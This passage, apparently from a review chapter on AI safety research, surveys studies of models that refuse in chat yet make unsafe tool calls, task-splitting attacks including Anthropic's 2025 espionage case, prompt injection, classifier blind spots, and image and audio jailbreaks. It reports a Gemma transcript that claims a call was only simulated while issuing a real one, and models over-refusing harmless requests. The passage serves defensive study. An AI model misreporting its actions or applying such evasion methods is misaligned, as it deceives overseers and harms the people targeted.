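Besides refusing and acting in the same run, a model can refuse a request in chat and then comply without objection once it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this with 2,304 matched prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus a jailbreak or added pressure. Their main measure includes only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, so a model that seldom refuses can't distort it.

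| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share followed by an unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. A chat refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to which model is safer with tools. Adding pressure to the prompt widened the gap between chat and tool use for only two of the five models, so pressure isn't the main cause.

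Command R's 10% score should be interpreted as carefully as Claude's score above. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests.

Part of the gap in these figures may come from wording rather than from access to tools, because the versions with tools mentioned the tools by name and the chat versions did not. The models are also fairly small and several are old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the agents that companies sell now.

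One transcript helps explain how a refusal and a tool call can appear together. A user claiming to be a company's general counsel told Gemma to retrieve a restricted, privileged legal file. In its reply, Gemma declined, offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool, and stressed that it had only simulated the call. But the log contains a complete call for the file, and the software that carries out tool calls treats a demonstration in the right format as a real command.

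### Restoring the refusal signal

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues examined the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusal, which hobbyists erase from open models. Just before each model responded, they measured how strongly its activity pointed in that direction. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available than in the matching chat. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well.

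The weak signal seems to be only part of the problem. Restoring it to its level in chat stopped 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It stopped 90% in Gemma, although Gemma made few unsafe calls to begin with.

In most of the successful cases, the model made no tool call. When models still called a tool after the signal was restored, 80% to 96% of their calls were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it chooses.

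A stronger signal reduced unsafe calls further but interfered with ordinary work. For Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe call from 54% to 24%, but tool use on harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. A weaker setting worked better for Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no drop in tool use on harmless requests. No setting tested on any model removed nearly all unsafe calls and left the model useful.

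The direction used in the experiment may also be a poor measure of refusal. Erasing it should have made Qwen and Gemma refuse less in chat, but they refused more, so a better measure might recover more of the missing behaviour. The experiment rules out this particular repair, but it doesn't show that refusals in text and in action are separate inside the model.

### Safety wording and more refusal training

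Both safety prompts and further training can make refusals carry over to tool calls, but neither does so completely. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points in all six models. It also reduced the gap in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. The gap fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but Qwen still made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

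Safety wording seems to work mainly by stopping models from using tools at all. GPT-5.2 used no tools in 22% of runs under the neutral prompt and 67% under the safety prompt. Among runs with a tool call, the share with no forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. Using no tools was still an improvement here, since the model should have declined these requests, but it would be less useful to a company whose agent has to use some tools and avoid others.

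Nawal and colleagues tested whether more training in text would help. They used seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and 296 harmful requests, each asking the model to fetch and use a particular web page. Before this training, the models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. These refusals came in the same turn as the call, before the tool had returned anything, so the models could not have been reacting to the page's contents.

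The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test.

| Model | Calls for harmful requests, before → after | Calls for harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
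| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100% |

In Mistral Nemo, Hermes and Llama 3.1, training only on text cut harmful calls by 20 to 62 percentage points and left harmless tool use almost intact. This is the best evidence that refusals in words and in actions have something in common that training can change. The other four models did less well, with Llama 3.2 losing some of its harmless tool use, Granite and Mistral 7B no longer using the tool at all, and Qwen starting to produce repeated tool-call markers. The researchers used one recipe and trained each model once, so the failures may be due more to the recipe than to the models.

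The actions the test counts as harmful are also mild. The tool only reads a page, which injures nobody, and the harm comes from what the model writes afterwards. On average, 74.5% of the answers that followed a harmful call were harmful.

Models could also give harmful answers without calling the tool. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B called the tool for 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and its overall rate of harmful answers, 67.2%, was the third highest. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest model, so replacing text tests with action tests would miss harmful answers like these.

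### Training refusal as an action

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models on complete agent tasks and made refusal one of the tools the models could choose. At each step the model makes a plan, may write out a safety check, and then acts, answers or calls the refusal tool, which ends the task. During training, another AI model compared pairs of trajectories (full records of an agent's steps) for the same task and picked the safer and more appropriate one. A trajectory that refused at once could therefore beat one that refused only after several unsafe steps.

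On the AgentHarm tasks, which the researchers hadn't used for training, this halved the harm score of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusal rate from 74% to 87%. The explicit safety check seems to matter, because a version trained without it refused only 59% of the tasks, even though it had the same refusal tool.

The results for Microsoft's Phi-4 were mixed. The original model refused 94% of harmful tasks but also 43% of harmless ones. Training reduced unnecessary refusals to 19%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful tasks to 88% and slightly raised the harm score. This may be a good trade for a product, but it shows that training on actions doesn't always make an agent refuse more.

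### Incomplete or undertrained

When agents carry out openly malicious tasks, it is mostly because they are undertrained. A model asked to order a fake passport should stop, as it learned to do in chat. A few words in the system prompt, 80 written refusals or training on whole tasks can each make it stop more often, though the improvement varies widely between models. Developers can reasonably expect to reduce these failures with the methods they already have.

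The harder case is when an agent should do only part of a job, and more refusals won't solve it. For example, an assistant in a drug trial has to look up summaries of side effects without opening patients' records, often when the same tool gives access to both. Chat models mostly learned whether to answer a request, and the experiments that strengthened refusal mostly changed whether the model acted at all. An agent also needs to judge each tool call and its contents, and there is little evidence on this so far.

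Refusal training as developers practised it for chat models is therefore incomplete for agents, in the sense defined earlier, because it still works on text but doesn't prevent harm done through tool calls. Better training can fix the model, but a rule that measures safety by counting written refusals would still be flawed. Under such a rule, the 211 GPT-5.2 runs that ended in a refusal after a forbidden call would all pass.

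## Multi-step tasks: classifiers that judge one message at a time

If a company can't rely on a model to refuse, it can still use a classifier to block harmful tool calls, including those an agent makes while saying it refuses. But the first classifiers judged one request or one answer at a time, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. Such a classifier can miss harm that someone has split across steps that each look harmless. It can also miss instructions that reach the agent through a web page or file, and harm in structured commands, which classifiers trained on prose handle poorly.

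### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of a divided task is a hacking operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

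The human operators chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of this work. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

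The group's software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security testers do the same jobs for clients, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms. The software kept track of the whole attack, and the instances worked without that context.

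Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, but does not name the system that flagged it. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. In the ten days after detection, investigators banned accounts as they found them, and the company notified victims and authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for detecting hacking, began prototyping an early warning system for autonomous attacks, and started developing methods for investigating large operations spread over many requests.

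This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which hasn't published the requests, so outsiders can't judge how innocent they looked. The company also reports that Claude hampered the operation by claiming to have passwords that didn't work and by presenting public information as important discoveries.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a controlled experiment to measure the effect of splitting tasks. Its benchmark, DeCompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, such as altering invoices or falsifying audit records, on a simulated company network with working databases, file storage and chat. The researchers gave each task to seven agents, both as a single instruction and as a series of about six smaller ones. They cleared the conversation after each smaller instruction, as if each came from a new account. Another AI model split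 the tasks, using only information about the task and the systems available.

Six of the agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. When given the tasks in parts, these agents refused at least one part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of them, and completed 43% to 68%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in operating the software.

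The researchers also ran three classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, on each part separately. The classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and in a sample of 150 parts, human judgement agreed with the labels 95% to 99% of the time. If each task had six parts and 3% of parts were flagged at random, a filter would interrupt only about one task in six (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%). A more accurate classifier would hardly help, because the parts are harmless when seen alone. A single-message classifier is therefore incomplete in the sense defined earlier.

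The percentages apply to tasks that the researchers designed to split well and to be hard enough that an attacker needs a capable model. Given whole tasks, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed never declined one, but it completed none. Splitting is therefore most useful to people who want the abilities of a strong hosted model. Anyone who had removed the refusals from an equally strong open-weight model wouldn't need it.

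### Instructions from web pages and files

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment assistant that screens a résumé. The applicant has added text implying that the résumé has already qualified, and the assistant schedules an interview. The employer's request and a message confirming the interview are both harmless. A classifier that inspects only the user's messages and the model's answers never receives the résumé.

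Showing the classifier more text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers single steps from agent runs, along with the user's request and the earlier steps. In some runs the user was malicious, and in others an injected instruction tried to take over a harmless task.

| Classifier | Harmful calls caught, malicious user | Harmful calls caught, injected instruction | Overall accuracy, injected instruction |
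|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% | 22% | 75% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85% | 2% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 100% | 56% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 89% | 92% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, both built for chat, recognised most harmful calls when the user had asked for something harmful, but missed most of those caused by injected text. In the injection test, 71% of the steps were harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have matched Qwen3Guard's accuracy. GPT-4o, a general model that the researchers used as a classifier, caught every harmful call but also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones, apparently because an injected instruction anywhere in the record was enough to trigger a flag, even if the agent had ignored it. The researchers also trained their own classifier, TS-Guard, on agent runs.

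### Commands that text classifiers read poorly

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user only asked it to check the invoice. The payment command names the right supplier and amount and contains no harmful words. It is unsafe only because the user didn't ask for a payment. To detect this, a classifier has to compare the command with the user's request and the tool's description, and much of this material is in JSON, a format of labelled fields and nested brackets.

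Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested 13 general models and 7 specialised safety classifiers on such records. They started with successful, harmless agent runs and used code to insert a fault, such as having the agent pass a secret access key to a weather service. The resulting set of over 1,000 runs covers 12 types of risk in four groups: prompt injection, leaks of private data, invented or unsupported details in tool calls, and outdated or misleading tool descriptions.

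Scores tracked skill with structured data. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, their correlation was 0.80 with a test of spotting errors in text written from structured data (the abstract gives 0.79) and 0.63 with a coding test, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. The makeup of the test behind these scores may partly explain this, since seven of its 12 risk types are technical faults, such as a missing currency unit, that have little to do with malice.

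Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their further conclusion that general models consistently beat the specialised classifiers. When asked for a plain verdict of safe or unsafe, the general models tended to flag safe trajectories, while the specialised classifiers tended to miss unsafe ones. Qwen3 1.7B, a small general model, flagged 99% of the unsafe trajectories but also all of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a specialised classifier, passed 98% of the safe trajectories but caught only 19% of the unsafe ones. Every model scored between 46% and 63% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe trajectories, so guessing would score 50%. When the researchers gave no list of risks, five specialised classifiers outscored all but one of the general models.

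Some models did better when asked for a more detailed answer, choosing among "harmless" and the four groups of risk. Qwen3 14B reached 83.6%, the best result in the study, but every model outside the Qwen3 family stayed below 60%. The results for this version include no specialised classifiers, some of which can use only their own fixed categories.

Accuracy was higher on trajectories with 15 or more steps than on those with five. But the researchers ended each trajectory at the step they had altered, so the evidence usually lay near the end. *TRACE* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which the agent's aim can shift gradually over a long trajectory and the few clues may be far apart.

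A correlation can't show that format itself causes errors, so in *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) changed only the format of the actions. Developers usually train and test classifiers on JSON, but many coding agents act by writing a line of Python or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The researchers used a program to rewrite the same actions in these forms, then converted them back to confirm that nothing else had changed.

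When actions were written as shell commands instead of JSON, the strongest general models' error rates changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. But four of the five specialised agent classifiers blocked many more harmless actions. Their false alarm rates rose by 21 to 47 points on one benchmark, and TS-Guard's went from 7.8% to 29%. They caught at least as many harmful actions as before. The fifth classifier, StepGuard, hardly changed, but five classifiers are too few to show why. A forty-line program that turned the commands back into JSON removed the effect, but it wouldn't work on arbitrary code written by an agent.

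Classifiers miss some differences even in JSON. Jiao and Anderson tested pairs of trajectories that had the same messages and final call and differed only in the description of the called tool. Three classifiers ranked the unsafe trajectory as riskier no more often than chance. Yet a simple measurement of their internal activity ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so the classifiers contained the information but their verdicts didn't reflect it. The pairs came from TraceSafe and involved details such as a missing unit, which is a much narrower test than the invoice example suggests.

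### Judging the whole exchange or the whole trajectory

The simplest improvement is to show the classifier the whole exchange, including the user's request, the conversation so far and the proposed answer or action. How much this helps depends on where the evidence of harm is. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger hid the user's request from a Gemini 3.8 Flash classifier, the share of harmful actions it caught fell from 83% to 76% on tasks from malicious users. The share stayed at 98% on prompt injections, because the classifier could still see the injected text in the record of earlier steps. A classifier that sees the whole exchange still can't connect the parts of a DeCompBench task, because each part starts a new conversation.

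*AgentDoG* presents a classifier of the same name that judges full trajectories. It labels a trajectory unsafe if any step was unsafe, even if the final answer is harmless. The paper reports results on ATBench, a set of 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, caught 95.6% of the unsafe trajectories, and 90.5% of the trajectories it flagged were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms but caught only 6.8%, because it often missed unsafe steps in the middle. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 caught 97.6% but raised more false alarms than AgentDoG.

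The laboratory generated ATBench by the same procedure as its training data, although with different tools, so the benchmark probably favours the laboratory's own classifier. Other researchers have obtained weaker results. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, AgentDoG scored 63.3 out of 100 on ATBench, possibly on a different version of the set, and 44.7 on TraceSafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that it flagged 63% of harmless steps on a prompt-injection benchmark, but they used it to judge single steps, and it was built to judge entire trajectories. *AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) describes a successor that also judges entire trajectories and is meant to need little compute.

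Jiao and Anderson built a classifier that uses internal activity directly. Their system, TACIT, passes a trajectory through an ordinary language model but doesn't let the model write anything. It takes a list of numbers x from one of the model's layers and calculates

P(unsafe) = σ(u · x + c)

Training sets the weights u and the constant c, and the function σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. This version averaged 80.7 on six benchmarks, and a refined version using several layers scored 86.2. AgentDoG, the best of the three open classifiers in the comparison, scored 62.3. TACIT was also the fastest, but much of its lead in score came from training on other examples from the same benchmarks. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training before testing on it, the lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7 against 61.1).

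### Checking each step before it runs

A classifier that judges a trajectory only after it ends is too late to stop a payment or a deletion, so TS-Guard checks each tool call before the call runs. It estimates whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call results from an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. It also writes a short explanation.

An earlier design stopped the whole task after an alarm, including the user's legitimate work. Mou and colleagues instead send the explanation back to the agent so it can choose a different action. They compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with prompt injections.

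| Agent and safeguard | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, stop after an alarm | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, stop after an alarm | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, explain and continue | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Mou and colleagues report 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average. This seems to mean percentage points, because the average attack success rate across their six prompt-injection tests fell from about 70% to 5%, a relative drop of more than 90%. They also report an improvement of about 10% in completing users' tasks, though it ranged from almost nothing to 16 points. In one of the tests, giving the agent the full explanation instead of only a safety rating reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 26% to 7%.

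The checks add some delay, and agents sometimes ignore the feedback. Both agents in the experiment are now old. TS-Guard blocked many harmless commands in the ToolRosetta experiment, so an agent that acts through shell commands would probably lose more legitimate work than these figures suggest.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers also train the models themselves to ignore injected instructions, and some publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. How often attacks succeed depends heavily on where the agent works. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts at an attack failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of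 cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that the model resists some attacks much more consistently than others. Even so, the success rate for one attempt greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

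Coding agents have continued to get better at resisting attacks. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model, on Claude Fable 5 in June, compared with 2.09% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. On tests of computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, so progress there is less clear.

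Greater resistance to misuse can make a model less useful. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests more reliably, but also refused legitimate ones more often. These are all Anthropic's figures for its own models. The tests differ too much to treat the fall from 57.1% to 0.41% as a trend.

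### Reviewing accounts and vetting users

A company has to connect requests from different conversations to find a task that someone has split across them. Kothamasu and colleagues describe a proposal to store each user's most recent requests and check whether they add up to something harmful. They point out that an attacker could use several accounts or give different parts to different models. The espionage group used more than one account. A company also can't see requests to competitors' models or to open-weight models that people run themselves.

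Account review can still catch patterns such as the speed and persistence of the 2025 operation. Anthropic has continued to publish its investigations, and the online catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group designations under Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. Account review also requires stored records, which reduces users' privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5.

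A company can also restrict its most dangerous capabilities to customers it has vetted. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to selected partners through the Project Glasswing programme, while paying members of the public got Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. Anthropic continued this arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the general-use version blocked from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

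Vetting provides context that a single request lacks. A network scan is ordinary work for a known security company, but it could be part of an attack if an anonymous account requests it. Some of the burden falls on legitimate users who haven't been vetted. Mowshowitz complains that a very broad range of biology questions triggers a switch from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Outsiders will find these safeguards harder to check than a classifier they can download and test. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. The company added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Only Anthropic has the usage records, so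 a regulator would need access to them to confirm this.

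## Image and audio input: requests that text safeguards do not read

All the safeguards described so far work on text, including the classifiers that check an agent's tool calls. Many models now also accept images, audio and video, which a text filter can't process. Whether a model refuses a harmful request in one of these formats depends on how well the refusals it learned from text generalize to that format.

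### How pictures and sound enter a language model

Many models that accept images are language models with extra parts. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A smaller network then converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them together with the typed words.

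Sound reaches models in a similar way to images. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models receive it as continuous measurements and others as a sequence of separate sound tokens. The tokens work more like text and may preserve more of the safety training. A product can also transcribe speech first, as ChatGPT did in 2023, so the language model receives only text.

Developers often add the networks that process images and audio after the language model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. These networks learn to convey what a picture shows, but a harmful picture may still not affect the model the way a harmful sentence does. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three open models. In two of them, harmful and harmless questions produced clearly different internal activity when typed, but overlapping activity when shown as text in an image.

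In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in ten newer open models. Out of about a million candidate neurons (single features inside the network) in each model, they found 48 to 130 that drive refusals of typed requests. Suppressing them cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. Refusals of pictures seem to depend on many weak signals, or on the model finding words in the picture.

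### The experiments of 2023

Gong and colleagues wrote harmful requests into pictures and sent them with harmless typed text. They tested 500 questions on six open models and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. The average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for pictures. Part of this difference comes from one model, CogVLM, which often gave meaningless replies to typed questions. Without it, the averages are 52% and 82%.

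A person could read the request in those pictures, but other attacks change the pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person and still push the model towards a harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues had a computer adjust pictures until open models began their replies with a chosen abusive phrase, and this worked every time. Attacks that changed up to 30 tokens of text succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, the language model inside one of those models. Pixels are easier to attack because their values can change by tiny amounts, which lets the computer improve a picture gradually, while a word can only be swapped for another word.

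Image changes that weaken a model's refusals can also be hard to see. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a panda and optimised it using only 66 hateful sentences, yet the resulting picture weakened refusals of quite different requests. When each pixel could change by at most about 6% of the brightness range, the rate of harmful answers about violence and crime rose from 50% to 80% on the open model MiniGPT-4. Making such a picture required access to the model's parameters, but the pictures also had some effect on other models, so keeping the parameters secret is only a partial defence.

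### How far the gap has narrowed

Li and colleagues tested the same 472 harmful intents in several forms. The table shows how often models refused when the request was typed, when it was written in a picture and when the picture showed the activity. In both picture conditions, the typed text was a neutral request for step-by-step instructions.

| Model | Typed | Written in a picture | Shown in a picture |
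|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

Writing a request in a picture helps an attacker much less now than it did in 2023. The average gap is about 5 points, compared with 38 in Gong and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different requests and measures. Li and colleagues think the models read the words and then refuse as they would for typed text. Pictures without words remain a bigger problem, though the 27-point gap probably overstates it, since a picture conveys an intention less exactly than a sentence and some of the answers may have been harmless.

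Hosted models from large developers show almost no gap between text prompts and prompts with images. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate answers to 726 hostile prompts, half text alone and half equivalent prompts with images. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26.2% of the text prompts and 27.4% of those with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was between 19% and 20% on both, and Pixtral Large gave harmful answers more often to text. But some of the image prompts paired a harmless picture with a harmful typed request, which a text safeguard could still read, so the test understates how hard it is to handle requests that exist only in the picture.

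Some models may also have become more likely to refuse requests that have any attachment. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy and self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no increase. Telling the affected models to ignore the image reversed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the rise. The blank image also reduced harmful answers to harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. Tests that compare typed requests with pictures therefore need a blank picture as a control, because researchers may otherwise mistake a reaction to the attachment for recognition of harm.

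### Speech, tone and background sound

On average, models are slightly more likely to give a harmful answer when a harmful request is simply read aloud than when it is typed. Peng and colleagues sent 246 requests to 12 models and got harmful answers to 17.0% of the typed versions and 21.5% of the spoken ones. A few models gave fewer harmful answers to the spoken versions, but at least two of them seem to have done so because they understood speech poorly.

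Jailbreaks can work better when spoken than when typed. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared typed and spoken forms of a jailbreak that hides the request in a story. On GPT-4o Realtime, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, speaking the jailbreak raised its success rate from 44% to 58% on one set of requests and from 40% to 67% on another. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate fell slightly. Related OpenAI models had looked much safer in *AHELM* (2025), where GPT-4o Audio refused 98% to 99% of spoken jailbreaks and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53%. Researchers had published those jailbreaks as an attack on GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have fixed that weakness.

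A speaker's tone of voice can change how often a model gives harmful answers, even when the words stay the same. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic voice to speak 520 harmful instructions in six emotional tones (*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*). MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the typed instructions, 3.3% of those spoken in a neutral voice and 8.0% of those spoken in an angry voice. The most dangerous tone differed between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers most often when the voice sounded disgusted, at 4.8%.

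Refusal rates can overstate how much more harmful a model's answers become when instructions are spoken instead of typed. In the same study, SALMONN 7B failed to refuse 20% of typed instructions and 87% of spoken ones, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 24% to 28%.

An attacker can also keep trying different voices. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), plain spoken requests got harmful answers from ten open models 7% of the time. The rate was 46% when the researchers varied features such as accent, language, age and emotion, and counted a request as successful if any version worked. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that attacks combining speech with other audio succeeded 65% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 13% and 23% for two earlier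 audio attacks.

### Training, classifiers and transcripts

The most direct fix is to include pictures and recordings in refusal training. This may explain the nearly equal results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Ford and colleagues saw only the answers and couldn't check how the developers had trained the models. Building a model to handle images from the start doesn't seem to be enough, because Li and colleagues found the same imbalance between text and pictures in models that their developers describe as natively multimodal.

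Developers can also use classifiers that take in images and sound directly. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models and specialised classifiers. When harmful requests came in a single form, these systems caught on average 86% of those in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video. Two systems inflate the video average, because they caught nearly every harmful video but also flagged at least half of the blank control videos. Without those two, the average is 31%.

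The classifiers also struggled when a harmless sentence and a harmless picture were dangerous only together, catching 39% of these cases on average. They wrongly flagged 46% of harmless pictures when the accompanying text resembled the wording of known jailbreaks. Fine-tuning two of the general models as classifiers improved detection but made false alarms more common.

SALMONN-Guard, an audio classifier that processes speech and other sound together, cut the success rates of the two earlier attacks to 0% and 3%. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues had less success with another audio classifier, VoiceShield. It nearly eliminated one type of spoken jailbreak but barely affected the attack that tried many voices, which still succeeded 44% of the time. VoiceShield also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17% to 31%. A defensive system prompt worked better against attacks, cutting the average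 success rate from 25% to 6%, but the models then refused 46% of harmless requests.

A cheaper approach is to convert the input to text and use the older safeguards. In *AHELM*, systems that transcribed speech and passed the text to GPT-4o refused 98% to 99% of the spoken jailbreaks, about the same as GPT-4o Audio. A transcript also removes tone of voice, so angry and calm speakers get the same check if the transcription is accurate. But it may leave out background sounds that change the meaning, and it doesn't help with jailbreaks that already work as text.

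Text recognition lets text safeguards check writing in pictures, but it misses pictures without words. Gong and colleagues made versions of their attack that hid the writing from text-recognition software, and another version that split it into harmless-looking pieces. Neither adding noise to the pictures nor changing the system prompt stopped the original attack.

Pixel attacks need a different repair because the harmful pattern isn't text. Qi and colleagues tried adding noise to their altered pictures and having an image generator restore them. For heavily altered pictures, this cut the share of toxic answers from 67% to between 30% and 39%, near the 35% they measured with an ordinary picture. The method worked worst on the least visible changes, where two of the three settings lowered the share only from 54% to 48% and 50%.

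### Screenshots

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen receives web pages and documents as screenshots. These can include adverts, messages and photographs from strangers, any of which can carry a prompt injection. Text recognition can recover visible instructions from a screenshot, but neither it nor a person watching the same screen would detect an injection made by altering a picture's pixels.

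Carlini and colleagues considered this kind of attack in 2023, but they tested chat models, so their results don't show how often such a picture would take over a current agent. Screenshots may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6, as described earlier, resisted prompt injections less well in a graphical interface than in a coding environment, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

Screenshots could also make agents refuse too often. If attaching an image makes a model more cautious, an agent that sends a screenshot at every step might be too cautious throughout a task. Zhang and colleagues tested only single requests, so this is a guess.

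### The EU ban on nudification apps

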